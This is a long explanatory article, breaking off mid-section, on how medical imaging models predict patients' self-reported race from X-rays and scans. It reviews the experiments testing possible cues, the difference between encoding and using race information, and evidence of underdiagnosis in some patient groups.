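# Why clinicians cannot see how medical imaging models predict race, and why the behaviour is hard to monitor or remove

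## What radiologists and models each take from an image, and what was believed before 2021

Medical imaging models are computer programs that take an X-ray, CT scan or mammogram and make a prediction, usually the probability that the patient has a certain disease. Since 2021, researchers have found that these models can also predict a patient's self-reported race, often with high accuracy. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images, know of no sign in them that would let a person do the same. This matters because some diagnostic models miss disease more often in Black patients than in White patients. If a model's diagnoses depend partly on race, a clinician looking at the same image has no obvious way to notice.

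### How a chest X-ray becomes a picture

A chest X-ray is made by passing a beam through the patient onto a flat detector. Bone absorbs much of the beam and air-filled lung very little, so the chest casts a kind of shadow on the detector. *Diagnostic imaging costs before and after digital tomosynthesis implementation in patient management* (2014) describes a detector in which a layer of caesium iodide turns the X-rays into light, photodiodes turn the light into an electrical signal, and electronics record the signal at each point as one of 16,384 grey levels.

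Staff control the exposure by setting the X-ray tube's voltage, its current and how long the current flows. The voltage determines how easily the beam penetrates the body. These settings vary between hospitals. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography* (2026) reports a typical 105 to 110 kilovolts, while *A Pilot Study Protocol for AI-Assisted Interpretation of Chest X-rays* (2026), written for a project in Uganda, specifies 70. The voltage can also depend on the patient's age. The machine in *Contemporary 0.55 T MRI for Lung Disease Assessment in Children* (2026) came with presets of 80 kilovolts for the youngest children and 125 for adults.

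The patient's position also changes the image. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam travels from back to front. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2019) point out in *Age prediction using a large chest X-ray dataset* that critically ill patients often cannot stand for this. They therefore more often get a front-to-back image, in which the heart lies farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. A model that can distinguish the two views has a clue to how ill the patient is, apart from anything in the lungs.

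The raw recording appears to lack contrast because it covers such a wide range of intensities (*Advances in multiscale image processing and its effects on image quality*, 2022). Software adjusts the brightness and contrast, sharpens edges and suppresses noise to produce a picture that ranges from black for air to white for bone. The processing settings can vary even between scanners of the same model. Breger, Biguri and colleagues used two such scanners at one Cambridge hospital trust, where radiologists had chosen different settings for each (*A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, 2025).

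A patient's condition sometimes affects how their X-ray is processed. *Integrating medical physics into an EMR‐based radiology feedback system for quality improvement* (2025) describes a complaint that the X-ray of a patient in a wheelchair had too much contrast, making the lungs almost impossible to assess. Staff had used a movable detector because the patient could not stand at the wall. Physicists found that the software had optimised the grey scale for the wrong part of the body, and that the same fault had spoiled other front-to-back images from that room.

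The last step is windowing. The viewer picks a range of recorded values and stretches it across the screen's full scale from black to white. If the window runs from 4,000 to 8,000, small differences inside that range become visible, and everything above 8,000 turns the same white. *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part II)* (2023) reproduces a mammogram in which the setting that brings out the thin outer tissue reduces contrast in the tissue further in. A radiologist can move the window back and forth, whereas a model usually receives one fixed version of the image. But the model receives it as numbers, so a difference of a single grey level, too small for anyone to see, is still present in its input.

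### What radiologists look for

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (2025) notes that chest X-rays are the most frequent imaging examination in the world and are hard to read because structures of different density overlap. Radiologists train to pick out findings, which are visible signs of disease or injury. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) worked with nine findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a nodule and pneumonia. Race, age and sex are not findings, and radiologists normally get age and sex from the patient's record.

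When researchers do ask radiologists to judge such things from the image alone, the results are mixed. In *Assessing the Performance of Automated Prediction and Ranking of Patient Age*, MacPherson, Muthuswamy and colleagues (2022) showed three radiologists chest X-rays of 200 patients with normal scans. The radiologists' age estimates were off by 11.84 years on average, compared with 3.53 years for a model. The radiologists did somewhat better when asked which of two X-rays of the same person was taken later. They were right on 67.1% of the pairs they attempted, compared with about 60% expected from estimating the age in each X-ray separately.

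Radiologists perceive some things in an image that they cannot put into words. In one case from Karargyris and colleagues, a model estimated a 21-year-old patient's age as 35. A radiologist guessed between 30 and 50, found the anatomy normal, and could say only that a younger patient's image would typically look "cleaner".

Radiologists do not seem to form even a vague impression of this kind about race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The radiologists judged sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only marginally better than by guessing. Three readers is a small number. None of them had practised the task, so the test does not show whether a person could learn to do it with feedback.

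### How a network reaches a diagnosis

Nearly all current imaging models are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations on the pixel values. Millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the result. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) describe how a network is trained. The weights start at random values, and no one ever tells the network what a lung is. The network makes a prediction for an image, and the training program compares it with the known answer and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this for every image in the training set.

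Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide such a network into two parts. The backbone, which contains most of the layers, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The prediction layer, the last one, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. A common design for chest X-rays has 1,024 features. If we write them as z₁ to z₁₀₂₄, the probability of disease is

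p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b),

where the w's are the weights of the prediction layer, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

The features are not labelled. Training rewards only the right final answer, so a feature can be any quantity that helps to produce it, whether or not a doctor would recognise it. If we replaced the 1,024 features with 1,024 different mixtures of them, from which the originals could be recovered, a prediction layer with suitably adjusted weights would give exactly the same diagnoses. We therefore cannot infer from the diagnoses alone that one feature stands for heart size and another for bone. An engineer can print every feature value for a patient and still not know whether race influences them.

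### How researchers test a model

Most results in this field are given as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three patients with pneumonia, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two patients without it. There are six ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For race, the two groups might be patients who are Black and patients who are not.

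We cannot tell from a high AUC how a model achieved it. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A rule that ignored the images and scored every Mount Sinai patient higher reached an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily have learned the same rule, because one the team trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images.

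The hospital is a confounder here, meaning a variable linked to both the image and the diagnosis, and it can make a model appear to have detected disease. Studies of race prediction have the same problem. In the sample that Glocker and colleagues drew from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients. A model that could estimate only age would therefore predict race better than chance in that sample.

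A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on a network for detecting collapsed lungs. The network's AUC was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. It did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

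External validation, which tests a model on data from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, can expose such problems. The best pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that external validation misses shortcuts that also work in the new hospital. If men are more likely to have the disease in both places, a model that relies on the patient's sex will pass the test.

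A probe tests what information a model's features contain. The researcher freezes the backbone's weights, removes the prediction layer, and trains a small new classifier on the same features to predict something else, such as race. If the probe predicts race better than chance on new patients, the features contain information about race. Yang and colleagues used a probe on a model trained without race labels and got an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients, on the same 480 X-rays from which the radiologists could not identify race.

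A probe can show that a model encodes race, meaning that its features contain information about race. Encoding is easily confused with use, which means that this information changes the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues stress that encoding does not establish use, since the prediction layer may give no weight to the combination of features from which a probe predicts race.

### What "race" means in these studies

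In this research, a patient's race is the one entered in their record. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) defines race as a social, political and legal construct that arises from how others see a person and how the person identifies. The paper uses self-reported race and distinguishes it from genetic ancestry. There is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them.

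The researchers chose self-reported race not only for convenience but also because they were concerned with discrimination, which is based on perceived and declared identity. Doctors almost never know a patient's genetic ancestry when they make a decision.

Categories for self-reported race differ between hospitals, and Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because their datasets recorded them in different ways. Yang and colleagues add that physicians rather than patients supplied some of the entries, which introduces errors. Predicting self-reported race also does not show that a model has found a biological boundary between races. The model could be using anything that differs between the groups in a given set of hospitals and leaves a trace in the image, such as body build, illness, or the way staff took the picture.

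### What models could already predict before 2021

By 2020 it was clear that medical images hold more personal information than doctors take from them. Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted age to within 3.26 years on average and sex with an AUC of 0.97. They predicted systolic blood pressure less well, with an average error of about 11 mmHg, compared with less than 15 from guessing the average for everyone. The paper also reports, in a single sentence, that the method could infer ethnicity. Agreement with the recorded category was 0.60 in one dataset and 0.75 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

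Chest X-rays gave similar results. Karargyris and colleagues' model predicted age to within nine years for 94% of patients on back-to-front images. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, predicted sex with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 in three datasets, and obesity with an AUC of 0.91 in the one dataset that recorded it. They found the result for sex somewhat surprising because people find the task difficult. They also showed that models can easily use such attributes as shortcuts. When they selected training patients so that sex and heart failure coincided perfectly, the AUC for heart failure on a balanced test set was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a model trained without that skew.

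Jabbour and colleagues also tried to predict race, and got an AUC of only 0.66. They suspected that other attributes explained even this result, since age alone predicted race in their data with an AUC of 0.61. The evidence available in 2020 therefore suggested that chest X-rays held little information about race, unlike sex or age. In hindsight the test was weak, because the dataset had only 1,296 patients, 9% of them Black. The team held back a fifth for testing, so the AUC rests on perhaps two dozen Black patients, and its confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79. Later work with far larger datasets reached AUCs of 0.91 and above on X-rays.

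That matched what radiologists already assumed. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread but unspoken belief that a patient's race is almost impossible to identify from medical images, and that most imaging tasks are "race agnostic", meaning that race does not affect them. On that view, developers could keep race out of a model by giving it only the images.

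## Finding race in medical images without finding the cue, 2021 to 2022

In July 2021 a team led by Judy Gichoya, of Emory University's radiology department, posted *Reading Race*, which contradicted this view. The team showed that ordinary neural networks could predict from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms whether a patient was recorded as Black, White or Asian. They tried several explanations for how the networks did this, but none accounted for the predictions.

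Gichoya says in Emory University's *reading race* that the team posted the paper before peer review because the findings were so troubling that other researchers should be able to work on them. They also released their code in case someone could see what they had missed. Some editors objected to publication without review, and other critics doubted that the team had checked every possible source of racial information in the data. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2022. Ridley (2022) says in *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI* that several rounds of review led to significant changes and new experiments, but the conclusions stayed the same.

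Earlier results were mixed. Gichoya and colleagues mention that a network Pierson and colleagues built to grade arthritis in knee X-rays could not identify patients' race, while one by Yi and colleagues could tell chest X-rays of US patients from those of Chinese patients. But networks can easily tell apart images from different hospitals, as the US and Chinese images presumably were.

### What the networks could do

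The team trained the networks in the usual way, but to predict race instead of disease. They used three standard designs (ResNet34, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0) and three large collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and Emory's own). They tested each network on patients held back from the collection it was trained on, and then on the other two collections. They also trained networks on chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. Those datasets had no Asian patients, so these networks only had to distinguish Black patients from White ones.

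| Images | Patients in the dataset | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96 (CheXpert), 0.98 (Emory) |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.97 (Emory) |
| Chest X-rays, Emory | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.97 (CheXpert) |
| Chest CT, National Lung Cancer Screening Trial | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 (Emory), 0.90 (Stanford) |
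| Mammograms, Emory | 27,160 | 0.81 | none |
| Neck X-rays, Emory | 997 | 0.91 | none |
| Hand X-rays, Digital Hand Atlas | 691 | 0.87 | none |

The chest X-ray figures in the table are for Black patients, and those for White patients are similar. For Asian patients, the scores of the networks from Boston and Stanford dropped to about 0.91 at Emory, where only 3.6% of the patients were Asian. All three network designs scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on Emory's chest X-rays, so the choice of design made little difference.

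A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. The network scored every slice separately, and the team averaged the scores for each patient. Averaging raised the AUC from 0.92 for a single slice to 0.96. Averaging the images in a mammogram examination raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.81.

The results from the smaller datasets are less reliable. The team tested the hand X-ray network on about 138 of its 691 images, and the article gives its AUC as 0.91 in one table and 0.87 in another, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.89. The Stanford CT dataset included only 23 Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues left out significance tests, citing the large size of their datasets and effects, which is reasonable for the chest X-rays but not for the smaller datasets. The main evidence that networks can predict race comes from the chest X-rays of more than 200,000 patients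 in three cities, and it is very strong.

### The explanations the team tested

The team had two ways of testing several possible explanations, such as body build, disease and bone density. One was to train a model to predict race from the suspected variable alone, without the image. If body build were the whole explanation, a model given only the patient's build should do about as well as the network. The other was to hold the variable constant, or remove it from the image, and see whether the network could still predict race.

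Body build was an obvious candidate for the cue because a chest X-ray shows how much tissue surrounds the ribs, and average body composition differs somewhat between racial groups. But body-mass index (weight divided by height squared) predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 in CheXpert. When the team grouped patients by body-mass index and tested the image networks within each group, the AUCs were still between 0.92 and 0.99.

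For mammograms, the team tested breast density, the share of the breast made up of glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. Density alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.54, and density combined with age reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

The network could have inferred race from signs of diseases that are more common in some racial groups. Black Americans have higher rates of heart disease than White Americans, for example, so an enlarged heart could have been a cue. The team tested this by predicting race from only the diagnoses attached to each X-ray. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.52 to 0.57 in CheXpert. They then tested the image network only on patients whose X-rays were labelled as showing no finding. The AUC for Black patients was 0.949, slightly higher than the 0.940 for the whole dataset. If the network had relied on signs of the labelled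 diseases, it should have done much worse on these patients.

The team also tested whether the networks were using bone density. Black patients have denser bones on average than White patients, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The team clipped the brightness of each image at 60%, so that everything above that level became the same shade. MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* explains that this was meant to hide the difference between thicker and thinner bone. The networks still reached AUCs of 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 in CheXpert. When the team tried to predict race from the average brightness of different tissues, the AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

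The team acknowledged that they had no way to check how much bone was still visible after clipping. Capping a rib's brightness leaves its outline and the less dense parts of the bone in the image. The result makes it unlikely that the brightest pixels carry the signal, but it does not rule out the skeleton as the source.

The team also considered whether the networks were detecting traces left in the body by a lifetime of discrimination and environmental stress. Such traces should build up with age, and might differ between men and women because of their work. But the networks predicted race about equally well in all age groups and in both sexes.

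Finally, the team used the Emory data to predict race from age, sex, disease and body build together. Three different methods gave AUCs of 0.64 to 0.65, while the image networks scored above 0.95. This is the most informative of these comparisons because it allows for several variables each contributing a little.

### What happened when the team degraded the images

None of the obvious explanations accounted for the result, so the team tried to find where in the image the information was. They removed one part or aspect of the image at a time and measured how much the AUC fell.

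A low-pass filter keeps an image's coarse component, which holds gradual changes in brightness such as the overall shape of the chest, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine component, which holds edges and texture. A number called the diameter sets the dividing line between the two. With a larger diameter, a low-pass filter keeps more of the image and a high-pass filter removes more.

Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the filter diameter fell to about 10, by which point the images were badly degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images predicted it well up to a diameter of about 100, by which point no anatomy was recognisable and the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. The coarse and fine components of an image therefore each contain enough information to predict race without the other.

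The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more. It fell at lower resolutions but was still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels, where an image is only 16 grey squares and no one could make out a rib or a heart.

Adding noise or blurring the images lowered the networks' performance much more, to an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80 with noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. The fall from above 0.95 to around 0.7 on blurred images is large, although Emory University told the public that fuzzy and low-resolution images did not significantly affect the predictions. This fall is also hard to reconcile with the filter results, because blurring is a kind of low-pass filtering. Training may explain the difference. The team trained new networks on the filtered images, but the article's main text does not say whether they did so for the blurred ones. A network trained only on sharp images may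 fail on blurred ones even if the information is still there.

The team then checked whether the cue came from a particular part of the image. They used software to separate the lungs from the rest of the chest and tested the networks on each part. The networks predicted race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, but best from the whole image. The team also covered the regions marked as important by saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. These maps have limits, discussed later. Covering the marked regions lowered the AUC, but it remained at 0.67 or above.

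In another test, the team divided the X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to how well the model predicted race. In most cases, networks trained on one square alone did almost as well as those trained on the whole image, though some parts of the image held little information about race.

The team concluded that the information is spread over the whole image and over both coarse and fine detail, and argued that it would therefore be very hard to remove. The first claim follows from the tests, though some areas contribute much more than others. But the information could still have a single cause. Suppose technicians used a slightly different contrast setting for one group of patients. This would change the brightness of the whole picture and the sharpness of its edges, so the difference would show up in nearly every square of the grid and after either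 filter. Differences in the body could also produce this pattern, and the tests do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### How much the tests rule out

In the abstract of the published article, Gichoya and colleagues say that the networks' ability to predict race is not due to proxies for race. The evidence instead supports their more careful statement in the discussion that a combination of these proxies and other features could be partly responsible, but that they could not identify any specific one that explains the result.

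One reason is that the team could only test recorded variables, in the form they were recorded. Two people with the same body-mass index can carry their weight in different places, and an X-ray shows the shape of the shoulders, the thickness of the chest wall and the width of the ribcage. Likewise, a diagnosis is recorded as present or absent, while the image shows how severe the disease is and may show other conditions that nobody wrote down. So when body-mass index predicts race poorly, that doesn't show that body shape does too.

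The team also had to assume that technicians took the images in the same way for every group. They point out that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were X-rayed in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". They tested part of this assumption by training networks on images from a single model of equipment or a single hospital site, and these networks still predicted race well. Networks also did better than chance on CheXphoto, a set of photographs of CheXpert X-rays, though worse than on the originals.

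These checks make it unlikely that the networks were just recognising a hospital or a type of scanner. But exposure, position and image processing can vary between patients on the same machine. For example, if one group arrives at the hospital sicker than another, more of its X-rays will be taken front-to-back. Tests at other hospitals cannot rule out that the networks used these differences, because the same pattern could exist there too. Later studies found that acquisition parameters do account for part of the signal.

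The summary table in the published article lists an experiment in which the team trained a network on MIMIC-CXR after making the distribution of diseases equal across racial groups. The AUC was 0.75, far below the usual 0.94 to 0.98, and the main text does not discuss this puzzling result.

Taken at face value, the score of 0.75 is evidence that differences in disease account for much of the networks' success. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.949 for Black patients whose X-rays showed no finding. The network may have done worse because the team had to discard many patients to make the groups equal, which left less data to train on. If so, a network trained on an equally small sample with the diseases left unequal should also score about 0.75, but the article reports no such comparison. I think the result for patients with no finding deserves more weight because it comes with a confidence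 interval and a clear description, but the conflict is unresolved.

Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the low AUC of 0.66 that Jabbour and colleagues found in 2020. Jabbour's team had trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only the final layers on their own patients, which may have left it with features badly suited to the task. Gichoya's team could not check this because they had no access to the data.

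The small number of patients may be a sufficient explanation, but two other features of the earlier study could have mattered. All of its patients were in one hospital with acute respiratory failure, so how ill they were and how staff took their X-rays probably varied less than in a general collection. Jabbour and colleagues also applied histogram equalisation, which spreads the grey levels of each image more evenly to increase contrast. This would have removed some of the differences in overall brightness between images. If networks in other studies relied on those differences, the networks in this study would have had less information to use. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on these patients.

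### Whether people really cannot do it

Gichoya and colleagues argue that human oversight is of limited use against a model whose diagnoses depend on race, because radiologists cannot recognise race in these images. MIT EECS also says that even the most seasoned physicians cannot do so. This claim is central to the argument, but the main text of the article reports no test in which radiologists looked at images and guessed the patient's race.

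Later accounts repeat the claim without adding data. In *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification*, Clunie, Taylor and colleagues (2024) write that radiologists "perform randomly at this task", but they don't give the number of readers, images or correct answers.

Some indirect evidence comes from the team itself, which included radiologists who knew what the networks could do and spent months looking for the reason. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT computer scientist and co-author, told MIT EECS that they "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy". This is decent evidence that there is no obvious sign, but a radiologist might in principle be able to sense which group a patient belongs to without being able to name the cue, just as people can recognise a friend's walk without being able to say what is distinctive about it.

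There is fairly good evidence that radiologists, as they work today, cannot recognise race from a chest X-ray. The best direct evidence is the small test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, published three years after the Lancet article, in which three radiologists did only marginally better than guessing on 480 chest X-rays. I know of no such study for CT scans, mammograms or X-rays of the neck and hand, and none in which readers practised with feedback.

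MIT EECS describes a similar result with text. In a study led by MIT student Hammaad Adam, models predicted patients' self-reported race from clinical notes after the researchers had removed all explicit mentions of it. Human experts could not accurately predict race from the same notes. So clinicians' difficulty with images may have less to do with eyesight than with the kind of pattern involved.

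### How many weak cues can add up

A network can be right nearly every time about a patient's race when an expert sees no sign of it in the image, partly because the network gets feedback that radiologists don't. Radiologists get better at recognising pneumonia because they later find out who had it. But they don't usually have the patient's race in front of them when they interpret an image, and nobody tells them afterwards whether a guess about it was right. A network in training gets the correct answer for each of tens of thousands of images.

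A network can also combine a very large number of cues, each too weak to notice. The following example is not based on measurements from real X-rays.

Suppose that some quantity, such as the brightness at one point of the image, is slightly higher on average in group A than in group B. Within each group it varies from patient to patient along the usual bell curve, and the difference between the two averages is 0.1 standard deviations. The two curves overlap almost completely. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, the AUC is

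AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0.1 this gives 0.53. A person who judged by this cue alone would be right about 52% of the time.

Now suppose we add up 1,000 such cues for each patient, all independent of one another. The difference between the group averages grows in proportion to the number of cues, to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The random variation between patients grows only with the square root of the number of cues, to √1,000 ≈ 31.6, because high values in some cues cancel low values in others. The group averages are now 100 / 31.6 ≈ 3.16 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of Φ(3.16 / √2) ≈ 0.99.

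| Number of independent cues | Distance between the groups, in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.99 |

On this scale, the AUC of 0.65 that the team got from age, sex, disease and body build together corresponds to about 30 cues, and an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to about 840. A network could therefore gain a lot from cues that nobody had recorded, even if each one was trivial.

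A person would struggle to discover even one of these cues. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 1,600 images from each group, labelled with the patient's race, and would have to measure the right quantity in each. A radiologist reading unlabelled images one at a time would not notice the difference. Even someone who discovered all 1,000 cues would have to add them up for every patient.

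The AUC of 0.99 depends heavily on the cues being independent. In a real image, neighbouring points tend to be bright or dark together, and so do different parts of the same patient's body. If every pair of the 1,000 cues had a correlation of just 0.01 within each group, the AUC would be 0.75. The CT results show the same effect in real data. The screening scans had almost 400 slices per patient on average, but averaging across slices raised the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.96. If the errors in each slice had been independent, averaging would have separated the groups almost perfectly.

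So the example shows that a network could reach a high AUC without any cue that a person could see, but not that the networks did it this way. They might instead rely on a few strong cues that people miss for other reasons, such as small differences in grey level that are not visible on a screen. If there are a few strong cues, someone may find them and teach radiologists or technicians to look for them, whereas a complete list of hundreds of weak cues would be of little help to a person looking at an image.

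The Lancet article leaves open both possibilities and how much this affects patients. Gichoya and colleagues measured how well networks predict race. They state that they did not establish any new differences in how well diagnostic models work for different groups, and they relied on earlier studies for those differences.

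## Whether diagnostic models use the race information, 2021 to 2026

Five months after the *Reading Race* preprint, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that ordinary chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients than in other patients. Together, the two papers suggested that diagnostic models detect a patient's race and that this affects their diagnoses. Researchers have since tested this in several ways, but most of the tests provided weaker evidence than they first seemed to.

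### Which patients the models missed

Underdiagnosis means labelling a sick patient as healthy. The team studied it because hospitals may use models for triage, which means deciding whose X-ray a doctor sees first. A sick patient whom the model labels healthy goes to the back of the queue, while one given the wrong diagnosis still gets a doctor's attention, and the doctor can correct the mistake.

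The team trained the same kind of network on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on the NIH's collection, and on all three combined, which came to 707,626 images. Of these collections, only MIMIC-CXR supplied the patients' race and type of insurance. The networks gave each X-ray a score for "no finding", a label which means that the X-ray has none of the listed diseases. If the score passed a threshold, the same for all patients, the X-ray counted as clear. The underdiagnosis rate of a group is the share of its X-rays with a finding that the model calls clear:

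underdiagnosis rate = P(model output is "clear" | X-ray has a finding, patient belongs to the group).

In MIMIC-CXR this rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. Yang and colleagues later found especially high underdiagnosis rates for Black women in a model trained on X-rays paired with text.

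The opposite error, labelling a healthy patient ill, was less common in the groups with high underdiagnosis. If the models were just less accurate for these patients, both errors should have been more common, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labelling them healthy. They suspected that the models had learned this from medical records, because doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for instance, goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients than in White patients. The researchers added that a model's ability to detect race could do further harm.

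Gichoya's team had made a stronger claim in its preprint. After a probe predicted race from a disease model's features, the team concluded that such models were likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Glocker, Jones and colleagues disputed that conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021; final version 2023). They studied the same kind of disease model on the same patients. Their main argument is that a probe cannot show whether a model uses the race information it encodes.

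They explain this with a collection of coloured shapes, where one task is to tell blue from orange and the other is to tell crosses from circles. These tasks can relate in three ways:

- **Separate features.** Colour depends on one feature and shape on another. A network trained on colour needs only the first feature, so a probe for shape fails.
- **Shared features, combined differently.** Both tasks need the same two features but weight them differently. A probe for shape succeeds, although shape has no effect on the network's answer about colour.
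- **Shared features and shared answers.** Colour and shape go together, for example because most crosses are blue. Whatever separates the colours also separates the shapes, and a network trained on one task may rely on the other.

A probe can detect race in a model's features even when race has no effect on the diagnosis. Suppose a disease model has only two features, z₁ and z₂. Its prediction layer adds them to get a disease score, while race happens to show up in their difference, z₁ − z₂. A patient with features (3, 1) and another with (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4. A probe that subtracts the second feature from the first gets 2 for the first patient and −2 for the second, so it can tell their races apart, even though this difference doesn't affect the disease score.

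The prediction layer does the same kind of calculation as a probe, so if a probe finds no race information in the features, the prediction layer has none to use. If a probe does find some, the model might or might not use it. Even a high AUC doesn't show that it does, since the probe in this example is perfect and race still has no effect.

Glocker and colleagues then ran the probe on networks that could not have learned to use race as a shortcut. They got these AUCs on CheXpert:

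| Network whose features the probe used | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights, never trained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had not been trained on medical images, but a probe could predict race from its features about as well as from those of the disease models. Even with the untrained network's features, the probe did much better than guessing. Random weights don't pick out any particular pattern, but they preserve some of the differences between images, and the probe can learn from those.

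An AUC of around 0.78 is therefore not evidence that a network learned to recognise race while learning to diagnose disease. This also applies to the probe that Yang and colleagues used to outperform three radiologists.

Researchers still sometimes present the two kinds of evidence together. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports a probe AUC of 0.77 for race in a CheXpert disease model and an 8.7-point gap between racial groups in AUPRC, a measure of how well a model finds ill patients without false alarms. But AUPRC tends to be higher when a disease is more common, and prevalence varied substantially between the groups. Neither result shows that the model's diagnoses depended on race.

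### Training on race labels and comparing the features

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together from one shared set of features. They reasoned that if race is related to the diagnosis, training with race labels should affect how well the network detects disease. The network performed about as well as the ordinary disease model, with an AUC for "no finding" of 0.86 versus 0.87 on CheXpert, and 0.85 for both on MIMIC-CXR.

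The researchers raised the objection that the labels would add nothing new if the ordinary disease model already recognised race. In that case, a probe on the ordinary model should predict race about as well as the network trained on race labels, but the probe's average AUC was about 0.17 lower. So ordinary disease models encode much less about race than a network can extract from an X-ray, though they could still use what they do encode.

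One result from this experiment does suggest that race information can affect diagnoses. In MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary model missed 21% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) in Black patients and 16% in White patients. The network trained on race labels missed 26% in Black patients and 14% in White patients, widening the gap from 5 percentage points to 12. Both models had an AUC of 0.91 for Black patients.

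The AUC can stay the same because each group's AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients within that group. If a network lowers every Black patient's score by the same amount, their order and AUC don't change, but more of them fall below the threshold. Equal AUCs across groups therefore cannot rule out that a model uses race. The gap was found in a single network, though, and another training run might have given a smaller one.

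In a third test, the team directly compared the features of 1,000 patients from each racial group, after balancing the groups for age and disease. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features, called components, that vary most from image to image. In a disease model, the first component mostly separates patients with disease from those without. If race were closely tied to the diagnosis, the racial groups should also be separated on this component.

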